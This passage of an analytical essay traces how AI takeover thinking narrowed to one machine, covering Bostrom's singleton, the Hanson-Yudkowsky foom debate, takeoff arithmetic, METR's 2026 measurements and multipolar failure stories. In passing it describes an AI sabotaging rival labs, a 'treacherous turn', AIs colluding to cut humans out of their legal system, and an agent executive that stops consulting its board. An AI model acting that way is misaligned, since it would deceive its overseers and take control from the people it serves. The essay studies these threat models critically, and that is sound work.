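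Like Bostrom four years later, Yudkowsky raised the objection that it is too risky to depend on a single system, but he treated it as a factual claim for the AI to check. If a single Sysop was too risky, a friendly AI would see that and set up independent civilisations instead. He also said that if someone refuted his own two arguments, he would no longer have a reason to expect a Sysop. But this leaves the decision to the AI, and the objection matters most if the programmers have failed to make the AI friendly, in which case nobody can rely on it to notice the risk.

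The document that presents the Sysop as a hope also describes the corresponding threat. Yudkowsky wrote in it that an unfriendly AI of more than human intelligence, loose on the internet, would be "definitely a total loss for humanity". In the good outcome, the AI develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route, sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines, and offers each person a choice between staying behind and uploading with a six-billionth share of the solar system. The same AI with different goals could take the first two steps without making the offer. Drexler evidently did not object to a project of this kind, since the document opens with his praise for it.

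### From any world order to one machine

By 2005, Bostrom had defined the singleton as an abstract category with many kinds of member, and Yudkowsky had described one kind in detail. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) combined the two ideas, and the order of its chapters shows how the category narrowed.

Chapter 5 is about *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses. Bostrom asks whether the front-runner in a race to superintelligence will get one. The chapter's last section is called "From decisive strategic advantage to singleton", and forming a singleton is a separate step that the holder can choose not to take. By this point, the technological route to a singleton has replaced the others as the focus. Those others, such as a shared moral code or a gradual convergence of values, do not need a front-runner.

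In chapter 5, the holder of the advantage may still be human. The section "How large will the successful project be?" has subsections on monitoring and international collaboration, which concern governments. The focus starts to move away from people in chapter 6, which contains "An AI takeover scenario". If a project builds a superintelligence it can't control, the machine holds the advantage. Chapters 7 to 10 discuss what a superintelligent agent would want, whether doom is the default outcome, and how its makers might restrain it or shape its motives. Bostrom's 2005 example of an elected world republic could contain any number of conflicting goals, but the agent in these chapters pursues one set of final goals.

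Chapter 11, "Multipolar scenarios", considers at length what happens if no one gets a decisive lead. It runs to 26 pages, twice as long as chapter 5 and about a tenth of the main text. But Bostrom did not present this outcome as the safe option. The opening section, "Of horses and men", covers wages, unemployment and the Malthusian principle that a population grows until incomes fall to bare subsistence. Later sections have titles such as "Voluntary slavery, casual death" and "Evolution is not necessarily up". The chapter describes a world much like Hanson's upload economy. Hanson thought the poor copies in that economy would still find life worth living, whereas Bostrom saw the kind of evolutionary outcome that, in 2005, he had wanted a singleton to prevent.

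In the last part of the chapter, "Post-transition formation of a singleton?", Bostrom also asks whether a world that begins with several superintelligent powers might still end with one. He considers a second technological transition, superorganisms that benefit from economies of scale, and "Unification by treaty", which returns to the peaceful route in the 2005 paper. The chapter could easily leave readers more worried about a single superintelligence than before, because they can no longer assume that competition would solve the problem.

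Chapter 11, on multipolar scenarios, is also separate from the rest of the book's argument, and chapters 12 and 13 return to the problem of giving a superintelligence the right values. In the preface, Bostrom promises a study of "a superintelligent agent that attains a decisive advantage" and does not mention multipolar outcomes. He compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate depends on humans, and says that "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. That follows if the superintelligence is a singleton, but several machines of similar strength might obstruct one another, which might give people a second chance.

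The word narrowed to different degrees in later reference works. LessWrong's *Singleton*, last updated in 2020, keeps Bostrom's definition, but its first example is an AI after an intelligence explosion. It adds that a singleton may "obliterate" a civilisation on coming to power, which makes little sense for a democratic republic made up of that civilisation's citizens. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, created by a contributor named Pablo, gives global democracy and global totalitarianism as examples, and its definition doesn't mention machines. It does require humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent", which is stricter than the loose sense of "agency" that let Bostrom count a shared moral code. The word's neutral sense therefore survived, although a community already worried about AI gave an AI as the first example.

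### How much the concept explains

Bostrom's term "singleton" gave writers a convenient name for what a world state and an all-powerful computer have in common. It drew attention to the question of who would end up in charge, and the list of coordination problems gave readers a reason to think the answer mattered more than almost anything else about the future. Readers who take that list seriously will find it harder to see a world of many powers as the normal state to which things return.

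The concept may also have made a single machine seem more likely than the arguments justified, because evidence for one kind of singleton can look like evidence for every kind. Bostrom's trend from bands to nation states came about as people conquered one another, traded and signed treaties over thousands of years. If it supports anything, it supports a world government. But LessWrong cites the trend in favour of the singleton hypothesis in an entry that mentions an AI first. A hurried reader could easily conclude that history points towards a machine takeover, though no one knows how many readers have done so.

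Bostrom's concept came early enough to have influenced Yudkowsky, who knew of the singleton thesis by September 1998, almost three years before he published the Sysop scenario. The Sysop therefore cannot be called an independent discovery. Still, Yudkowsky's case for it rests on Egan's novel and the two failures of a divided world, and does not use the word "singleton". The focus on one decisive machine is also older than both ideas. Good's 1965 argument was about the *first* ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge quoted that passage to a new generation of readers in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* in 1993, before Bostrom had published anything on the subject.

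Learning about the idea of a singleton did not persuade people to expect one either. Hanson organised the 1998 discussion, and Bostrom's paper rests part of its case on his work, but Hanson went on arguing for a world of many minds for decades. The concept gave him a name for an outcome he still doubted.

The concept must have influenced the public mostly indirectly, through *Superintelligence*, since few people who picture a lone rogue AI have ever heard the word "singleton". *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, attributed his standing among transhumanists to "bringing order to ideas" that might otherwise never have survived outside the wilder parts of the internet. That seems about right for the singleton too. Bostrom ordered the possibilities, and his definition covers a parliament as readily as a machine. A reader who goes from that definition to one AI ruling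 the world must also believe that whoever builds the first superintelligence would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

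## The argument that the first superintelligence would outrun all others

Most people who expect one machine to end up in charge would say that picture became popular because the argument for it is good and readers who followed it came to agree.

The argument starts from Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines that are good at AI research build machines that are better at it. One project reaches this stage before the others, perhaps by only a few months, and goes through many rounds of improvement while its rivals are still working at the old pace, so even a short lead becomes a vast gap in ability. The leading project then uses its ability to stop the rivals from catching up, for example by sabotaging their computers or developing weapons they cannot defend against. This gives a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls the leading system, or to the system itself if its makers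 have lost control of it.

### What a lead is worth

The claim that a small lead becomes a vast one is partly a matter of arithmetic. If two projects both double their capability every *d* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead gives a factor of about 1.8, which can amount to a modest commercial edge. With a doubling time of one week, the same lead contains thirteen doublings and gives a factor of about 8,000, which can amount to the difference between one worker and a workforce of thousands. The argument therefore depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, though these figures are only illustrative because there is no agreed unit of general ability.

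The formula also shows that the ratio between the two projects stays constant while both double at the same rate, however fast that is. The ratio widens only if the leader doubles faster. Proponents of the argument expect this because a more capable system should be better at building its successor. Whether that advantage is enough to widen the ratio depends on the returns to capability. Let capability *C* grow at the rate *k* × *C*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress, and let the follower travel the same path three months later.

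If *p* is 1, both projects' capabilities double at regular intervals and the ratio between them stays fixed. If *p* is ½, capability grows only as the square of the time elapsed, and the ratio falls towards 1. The leader is four times as capable as the follower in month six, 1.8 times in month twelve and 1.3 times in month twenty-four. If *p* is 2, the leader's capability would become infinite on a fixed date, and the ratio is 1 + 3/*m* when *m* months remain, which gives 1.5 with six months to go, 4 with one month to go and 31 with three days to go. No real process reaches infinity, and if both projects run into the same ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, so the leader would have to act within those three months.

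Yudkowsky identified the returns on reinvested thinking as the key issue in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. But high returns alone would not let the first project outrun the others, because its lead must also be long compared with one round of improvement. If every better system takes a training run of three to six months, a project three months ahead gains at most one extra round, however quickly its AI thinks between runs. A program that could improve itself without retraining would not face this limit.

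The leader must also use its abilities to take control while it is still ahead. A cyberattack on a rival laboratory might take days, while winning elections or cornering the market in computer chips would probably take years. The rivals can also join forces. A leader 1.8 times as strong as each of two rivals is weaker than the pair, but one 8,000 times as strong can ignore any alliance they form.

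### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these conditions on the blog Overcoming Bias, briefly in June 2008 and then at length that November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden, runaway self-improvement.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program could improve whatever was doing the improving, which had stayed nearly fixed in both evolution and human invention. Natural selection produced enormously complex animals, but its own method barely changed, and on the rare occasions when it did, as with the arrival of sex, evolution entered a new era. Humans then invented writing and science, but none of their inventions redesigned the brain. Yudkowsky compared the difference to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a steady speed, the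 distance covered grows in proportion to time, but if the barrow's speed rose in proportion to the distance already covered, that distance would grow exponentially.

He also compared humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume and, by Yudkowsky's figure, shares 95% of human DNA, yet four chimpanzees together do not match one human in intelligence. A fairly small change in design had apparently produced a very large gain in power. Hardware left room for further gains, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. Even a week gives a two-gigahertz processor time for about 10^15 operations in a row.

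The chimpanzee comparison is decent evidence that improvements in intelligence can produce disproportionately large gains in ability. It is much weaker evidence that a single system would outrun all others, because humans outran chimpanzees as a population that shared what it learned, and no individual human outran all the rest. Yudkowsky himself described his comparison of AI with the history of life as an analogy that could support qualitative predictions at best.

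Hanson, arguing from the history of growth, asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keep the results to itself, and become strong enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have ever foreseen a technology in such detail, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the team's inventions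 did too little to improve the minds that produced them.

Hanson also looked at the few innovations that had changed the course of life or the economy. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have eliminated every rival form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, he thought, because people copied one another. He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead is larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices. Shared standards and information leaks reduce it, and so does trade, because a winner that buys from other firms makes them richer too.

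Hanson thought that the world economy might start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster within a century, and guessed that it would then double every week to every month. At that pace, by the formula above, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of between 8 and 8,000. His case against a single winner therefore depends on a short lead rather than slow growth. He expected the lead to stay short because competitors would buy, copy or hear about whatever the leader had made.

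Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have little knowledge to trade. Two systems with different designs might each learn what an apple is, but they would store the idea in forms the other couldn't read, so it would be easier for each to learn from scratch. Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always start with many incompatible styles and then settle on standards, and that an AI would need a huge stock of content, most of it inherited from people. He admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and called it pure fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks.

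Today's language models are neural networks that learn from raw text, which counts against both Hanson's confidence in Cyc and Yudkowsky's dismissal of neural networks. But that text is a vast store of content written by humans, which Hanson said AI would need, and developers build their models in similar enough ways that one laboratory can often use another's discoveries.

Near the end, Hanson said the real disagreement was about locality, meaning whether the runaway growth would happen inside one project or across a whole industry. He tried to work out what one project would need. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold. But by his measure, a single AI would have to become about as capable as everyone in the world combined to take over, or ten billion times as capable as one person, with the world's population rounded up. The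 AI would presumably start out much less capable than a person. Ten billion is about 33 doublings, which would take ten years at one every 3.6 months, or less than eight months at one a week.

Yudkowsky rejected this way of counting. He wrote that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred can do in a hundred years, so a head count is a poor guide to what a better mind could achieve. That seems right, and a takeover might also need much less than the combined strength of everyone alive, since most people would not fight back in a coordinated way. But neither point shows that the strongest AI would be far ahead of the second strongest.

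Both made concessions, several of them in the comments under the posts. Yudkowsky agreed with every item on Hanson's list of factors. He also said that his argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson pointed out that if others could see the AI after the first year, they would have a year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that organisations had kept secrets for two years before. Yudkowsky also said that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that AIs as a group won't outrun humans. He feared the group as well, because AIs that could read one another's code could easily agree to cut people out of their legal system. Hanson thought they would hesitate, since they would rely on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves.

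Hanson approved of someone working on Yudkowsky's scenario even if its chances were "rather small", but he objected that people who overestimated those chances would neglect other futures. He held roughly this view for years. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in September 2019 he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later.

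### A sudden jump in an otherwise ordinary world

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats these questions more cautiously than Yudkowsky's posts do, but its main argument also assumes a sudden jump in capability, and several of its conclusions depend on that assumption. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a system has to be far stronger than every other AI, which is unlikely if capability rises smoothly and many developers are close together. The claim that humanity gets only one chance assumes that people won't first have a long series of weaker, flawed systems to learn from by trial and error. The "treacherous turn" Bostrom warned of, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong, would be less surprising if clumsier systems had already tried it and failed.

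Without the jump, these dangers are less likely but still possible. People may notice a fault in an early system but be unable to fix it, or keep using the system because it is profitable. A different danger needs no jump. If machines come to do most of the thinking and hold most of the power, the future may follow their goals instead of human ones, even if thousands of them are evenly matched. This danger comes from the gap between machines and people, so the best machine's lead over the second best matters little. Christiano's scenarios are of this kind, and Yudkowsky's fear of AIs acting as a group is close to them.

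Drexler later remarked that writers had imagined the lone agent arriving in a world without other advanced AI. Many of the takeover stories make this assumption without stating it. An AI could easily break into the world's computers if humans using ordinary software guarded them, but it would find this much harder if the guards were AIs only slightly weaker than itself. Hanson had made a similar point in 2008, when he said that a newly designed AI in a world full of uploads would face many creatures stronger than itself.

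Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more recent case for many systems in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI able to perform any task that humans routinely can, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent receives the request, asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses them, and then combines the results.

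Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour a network of many agents. The most powerful model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents multiply to meet that demand. Agents can find and hire one another through common communication protocols, which several companies have already released. This looks much like the trade that Hanson expected and Yudkowsky thought impractical. If general intelligence did arise in such a network, its parts would belong to many owners, and no single project would have a lead to extend.

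But the economic argument is about everyday work. Someone who wanted to dominate the world would pay for the expensive model, and the existence of cheaper ones would not prevent this. The case also relies partly on the gaps in each model's abilities, so it weakens as individual models become more general. Tomašev and colleagues themselves allow for a sudden transition, in which a better program for dividing up tasks quickly makes the network far more capable. They add that a group of agents may act as a coherent whole, particularly if its members are copies of one model, and that people might not notice it had formed. A sudden jump in capability could then still produce a single powerful agent, in the form of the network.

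### AI research speeds up

For most of this history, nobody could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research. In 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

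So the loop at the start of the argument exists and is already measurable. This favours Yudkowsky, who insisted that machines doing research would change the rate of progress. But the loop runs through a large company with staff, suppliers and customers, which is closer to what Hanson described than a single program rewriting itself unnoticed. The effect of a doubled pace also depends heavily on who shares it. Suppose that developers had been doubling their capability every 7.2 months and that the leader alone moves to 3.6. Its advantage then doubles every 7.2 months and grows about tenfold in two years. If every developer speeds up together and the leader stays three months ahead, it goes from being 1.3 times as capable as the others to 1.8 times, and the ratio stays there.

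Anthropic evidently thinks that others could use what it knows. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Hanson's view that laboratories can learn from one another, since there would be little reason to hide discoveries that no competitor could use. But it also shows a leading developer trying to prevent the leaks that Hanson relied on, and his argument becomes weaker if leading developers succeed.

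Hanson had also doubted that an AI could go from weak to unstoppable without passing through a stage at which others could see it and intervene. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes something like that stage. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People can evidently observe the acceleration before it becomes catastrophic, though they may disagree about whether it has crossed a warning threshold.

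A company that starts behind can grow faster than the leader, as has happened with AI companies' revenue, which is easier to compare than their capability. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic's, which had been smaller, had been growing tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's rises by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.3 each year. However, revenue is an imperfect guide to what a company's best model can do, and neither company was trying to disable the other.

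### Who found the argument convincing

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recalls that thousands of blog readers, including its author, followed the 2008 debate as it happened. Many of them probably read a detailed case for a single winner there, along with the best case against it.

A post on the economics site Econlib, written when the debate came out as a free e-book, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive in a gradual and decentralised way, without a dramatic first-mover advantage. It also doubted that superintelligence was plausible at all, arguing that people learn more by observing the world than by imagining it. Hanson and the post each reject a particular premise. One would expect this if the argument itself was persuading people, because whether they expect one winner or many depends on whether they accept a fast takeoff inside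 one project.

The argument is also old enough to have shaped the picture from the start. Yudkowsky was relying on the idea of a self-improving AI by 2001, well before AI safety was a field that founders or funders could influence.

The argument spreads most easily in a shortened version, though. Yudkowsky liked to check whether an argument could be compressed to fit on a T-shirt, and offered three examples. The first was the question of what happens to the steady doubling of computing power once computers do the research. The second was that human and chimpanzee brains are so similar that the gains from better design must be steep. The third was to imagine an AI suddenly acquiring a thousand times as much power, when humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees. All three are reasons to expect a fast takeoff, but not to expect that only one AI will go through it, since a hundred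 AIs could improve quickly together. The step to a single winner depends on secrecy, copying and the length of the lead, which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over for weeks and which the slogans leave out. Some people who came away picturing one machine had probably been persuaded only that machines would improve quickly.

The explanation is weakest for people who stopped believing in the jump. By 2020, most respondents to the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had become less inclined to expect a lone superintelligence. If the argument alone had sustained the single-agent framing, the framing should have faded as belief in the argument declined. But five years later, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most AI safety methods were still designed for a single powerful system.

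People who expect many developers to advance side by side need a reason other than the first-mover argument to treat AI risk as a problem about one agent. One reason researchers have often given is that a scenario can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely.

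## Planning for the worst case

Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, observed that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe well below 50% and often concentrate on situations worse than those they think likely. Shlegeris thought that people confused several different reasons for doing this.

Someone who doubts that one AI will take over the world might still work on that danger for any of three reasons. The loss would be total and permanent, so it could matter more than milder disasters that are more likely. A design that stays safe even in the most powerful AI imaginable should also be safe in a weaker one. And people who cannot make one AI do what they want are unlikely to be able to manage many.

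### The size of the loss

In a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn defended the Singularity Institute's work by pointing to the stakes. He granted that neuroscientists or AI start-ups might find something that made the work irrelevant, but thought there was a real possibility that they would not. "To me it's as though we're trying to defuse a bomb," he said. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, understood the wish to be careful about possible dangers, but doubted that the comparison fitted at all.

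Tallinn's reasoning amounts to comparing expected losses, meaning each scenario's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. As an invented example, suppose that everything humanity could still achieve is worth 100 units. A lone AI takeover has a 2% chance of happening and would destroy all of it. A breakdown among many competing AIs has a 10% chance and would destroy 5 units before people repaired the damage. The expected loss is then 2 units from the takeover and 0.5 units from the breakdown, so the takeover is the greater concern even though it is less likely.

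| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone takeover | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Multipolar failure that people repair | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Multipolar failure that is permanent | 10% | 100 | 10 |

If people can repair a multipolar failure, the lone takeover has four times its expected loss, despite being one-fifth as likely. If the multipolar failure is also permanent, its expected loss is five times that of the lone takeover. Let *q* be the chance that a multipolar failure is permanent. Its expected loss is then 10% × (5 + 95*q*), which exceeds the lone takeover's expected loss of 2 once *q* passes about 16%, so someone who thinks one in six such failures would be beyond repair should rank them above the lone takeover.

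A risk can also be too unlikely to prioritize even when the stakes are high. If a lone takeover had less than a 0.5% chance of happening, it would rank below even the repairable failure.

Hanson accepted the logic of this argument but disputed its inputs. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, argued that a sudden takeover by one AI was still the main reason for society as a whole to worry about AI risk so early. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and in Hanson's view smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world. Outsiders rarely inspect these organisations' motives or approve their actions in advance. Instead, they sue, take their business elsewhere, shun the offender or vote for new rules. Hanson admitted that these methods sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show, but saw no reason why they should stop working on organisations that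 use AI, unless one AI outgrew everyone else combined.

Hanson also explained why a sudden takeover would call for early work. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he imagined advanced AI arriving all at once, at an unknown time, after two centuries on average. The chance of it arriving next year would be half a percent, which he considered high enough to act on. If AI instead arrives gradually, he thought, starting so early would be like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He thought futurists should study scenarios roughly in proportion to their likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences.

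Hanson expected many minds, but he still thought the possibility of a single AI taking over could best justify working on AI risk early. His view depended on the expectation that people could correct the failures of a multipolar world as they arose. This is more plausible for one rogue company than for a whole economy that no longer needs people, because the courts, customers and voters who would normally correct it may have lost their influence by then.

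An expected loss also measures the size of a problem but not how much anyone can do about it. Suppose, in the example, that extra research could cut the risk of a lone takeover by a tenth, but the risk of a permanent multipolar failure by only a hundredth. Work on the lone takeover would then reduce the expected loss by 0.2 units and work on the multipolar failure by 0.1, although the multipolar problem is five times as large.

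Shlegeris made a related point about where effort does the most good. Suppose humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest in the middle, as alignment research progresses. A small step forward then raises the chance of success about 25 times as much if the chance of doom is 50% as it does if the chance is 1% or 99%. Researchers who think doom is unlikely should therefore look for situations worse than they expect, and pessimists should look for better ones. This explains why an optimist might study a frightening scenario, but not why that scenario would contain one AI rather than many.

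### Designing for the strongest adversary

Yudkowsky used deliberately pessimistic assumptions from early on. *Creating Friendly AI* has a section titled "Assumptions 'Conservative' for Friendly AI", and in the 2008 chapter he treated it as conservative for an engineer to assume that the AI has absolute power, because this assumption exposes broken designs. An AI that is harmless only because it is too weak to do harm would fail this test.

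Shlegeris compared this way of working to cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, though they knew that most messages have no eavesdropper. A method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones, but the reverse may not be true. Pessimism is especially appropriate if the danger comes from something that is looking for weaknesses. If ten clever people check a hostile AI's plans for hidden tricks, the AI will probably think of one they miss, so blocking most of the tricks achieves little. Shlegeris put less weight than Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff but agreed with him about planning for the worst case, which shows that a person can stop expecting a sudden takeoff and still prepare for a single powerful opponent.

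The comparison with cryptography is imperfect, however, because AI dangers can't always be ranked from mild to severe. An eavesdropper who reads everything is at least as dangerous as one who reads half, so a defence against the first also works against the second. But an AI design that would be safe with absolute power can still fail under competition. If an AI stops to ask its owner before every important decision, that habit makes it safer when it is the only powerful AI in the world, however capable it becomes. In a market full of AIs that never stop to ask, the same habit loses customers, and the owner will be tempted to disable it.

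The phrase "worst case" doesn't determine how many AIs are involved, and some worst-case planners assume fierce competition among many developers. Shlegeris noted that researchers look for alignment methods cheap enough to survive in a competitive market partly because they don't want to rely on governments and companies coordinating, even if they expect some coordination. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, an essay on the website s-risks.org, uses the phrase for another programme, which aims to prevent particularly bad outcomes instead of concentrating on alignment with human values.

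### One AI before many

Christiano's own catastrophe scenarios centred on several AIs, but he still worked mainly on getting one AI to serve its user. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he thought most often about alignment, although he could imagine AI going badly in other ways.

The case for first learning how to make a single AI trustworthy is that most plans for a multipolar world depend on it. People might want AIs to negotiate treaties, watch other AIs for signs of trouble or explain a complicated economy to voters. An AI secretly pursuing something else couldn't do any of these jobs reliably. AIs that people could trust could also help work out the rules for everyone else.

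This may be the best of the three reasons, but it gives the least support for picturing a lone superintelligence. It is a reason to study one AI at a time, which is compatible with expecting millions of them, just as a factory can test cars one at a time even though they will share the road. It also doesn't settle whether aligning each AI would be enough.

### Ten AIs with a one-in-ten chance each

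"The Polarity Problem", a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, examines whether humanity would be safer with one superintelligence or many. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, because a "critical mass" of friendly AIs might be enough to protect people, and because even a weak humanity could join a coalition, as small states do.

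With several AIs, the risk depends heavily on what the aligned ones can do. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The probability that all ten are aligned is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

| What humanity needs | Chance with ten independent AIs |
|---|---|
| At least one aligned AI | 65% |
| An aligned AI as the eventual sole winner | 10% |
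| At least half of the AIs aligned | 0.16% |
| Every AI aligned | One in ten billion |

The 65% applies if one friendly AI can protect people from the other nine. If any one unfriendly AI can destroy everyone, for example with an engineered virus, humanity needs all ten to be friendly and would be far better off with only one AI. The 10% in the table assumes that the AIs fight until one remains and that each is equally likely to win, whether or not it is friendly.

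Having more AIs makes the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily better. If there are a hundred independent AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%, and the chance that at least twenty are is about 0.2%. Humanity is therefore nearly certain to survive if five aligned AIs are enough to protect it, but almost certainly won't if twenty are needed.

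Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also modelled when one AI can defeat another. The leader wins if its attack is ready before the follower, which starts later, can prepare a defence. If an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes five, a follower three days behind is ready on day eight and survives, while one six days behind would not be ready until day eleven. The length of takeoff doesn't affect the result because it delays both AIs equally, though an AI that came out of takeoff stronger might also attack sooner. In one of their examples, someone who expects the follower to be months behind, but attacks and defences to take only days, gives a single winner a probability of at least 92%.

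That example counts against the hope that having many AIs would be safer, since the ten AIs would soon become one. But the basic model has only two AIs, which cannot bargain to avoid a fight, and the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relaxed some of their assumptions later in the draft, but did not explore bargaining at length. They also warned that if many AIs survive and keep fighting, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if some of the AIs are friendly to humans.

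The calculation also depends on the AIs being independent. If all ten are copies of one model, they are all aligned or all misaligned, so the chance of at least one good AI is 10%, the same as with a single AI. With five copies of one model and five of another, the chance rises only to 19%.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how one malicious prompt or unusual situation could make every copy of an AI fail at the same time, and how a human supervisor might take the copies' agreement as evidence that they were right. The institute studies how groups of AIs fail, and the Australian government paid for its report on the subject, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

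Different models may also turn out well or badly together if they rely on the same alignment methods. The 10% in the thought experiment could mean that one AI in ten turns out well, or that researchers' methods have a 10% chance of working, in which case nearly all the AIs would be friendly or nearly all hostile. On the second reading, the number of AIs makes little difference to the odds, and studying one carefully is a sensible way to improve the odds for all.

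### Obedient machines in a race

Aligning every AI might still not save humanity. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes several scenarios in which people die out although no single human or machine is to blame. Critch wanted readers to notice processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

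In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that does the work of managers. Firms that adopt it negotiate faster and produce more, so their competitors have to adopt it too. The automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another, and they replace their remaining workers with machines, giving the workers generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that regulators can't show that anyone is being harmed. By the time people realise that these firms no longer work for them, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that humans need.

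Critch retold the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks and governments keeping up for longer, and it ended the same way each time. Correcting or shutting down one AI would not have changed the ending, because competition would have led another firm to do the same thing. Critch therefore wanted researchers to work on easing the competition as well as on aligning each AI.

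Critch's estimates contradict the assumption that multipolar failures are milder. He placed most of his probability of extinction from advanced AI on failures of this general type. In the discussion below the stories, he put the chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. Both outcomes are permanent, so by his estimates the expected loss from the multipolar one is at least three times as large.

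Christiano replied in the comments that the machines in the story did not seem to be aligned at all. If an automated chief executive really served the company's shareholders, it would explain to the board where things were heading. It would also spend some of the company's wealth on keeping people alive. In a fast-growing economy, this would cost so little that it would hardly slow the company down. Others added that governments with honest AI advisers would learn of the danger and could force a slowdown.

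Critch answered that by then the board would have told the executive to stop checking in so often, because the meetings slowed the company down. The executive might warn that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted, and the board would tell it to carry on anyway. Every board would wish the others would stop, but they would fail to reach a deal. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. Even a reliability of 0.9999 becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

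Christiano disagreed. He thought that an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while knowingly leading them to their deaths was a central example of misalignment. He agreed that an aligned AI would not automatically be good at bargaining.

Part of this disagreement is about how good an AI has to be before people call it aligned. Christiano has the better argument about the story's ending. Everyone in it needs oxygen, including the owners of the firms, so it is hard to see why AIs that understood and served those owners would let it run out. Critch is more convincing about the earlier stages. An obedient AI will take a risk if its owner insists, and owners who fear their rivals often do. His story about two countries with automatic retaliation systems is a simpler example. Each country installs its system to deter an attack, but a single false alarm starts a war that kills everyone.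 *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a later forum post, raises a similar worry from someone who thinks people can make AI follow an individual's intentions but is no longer sure about helping them do it.

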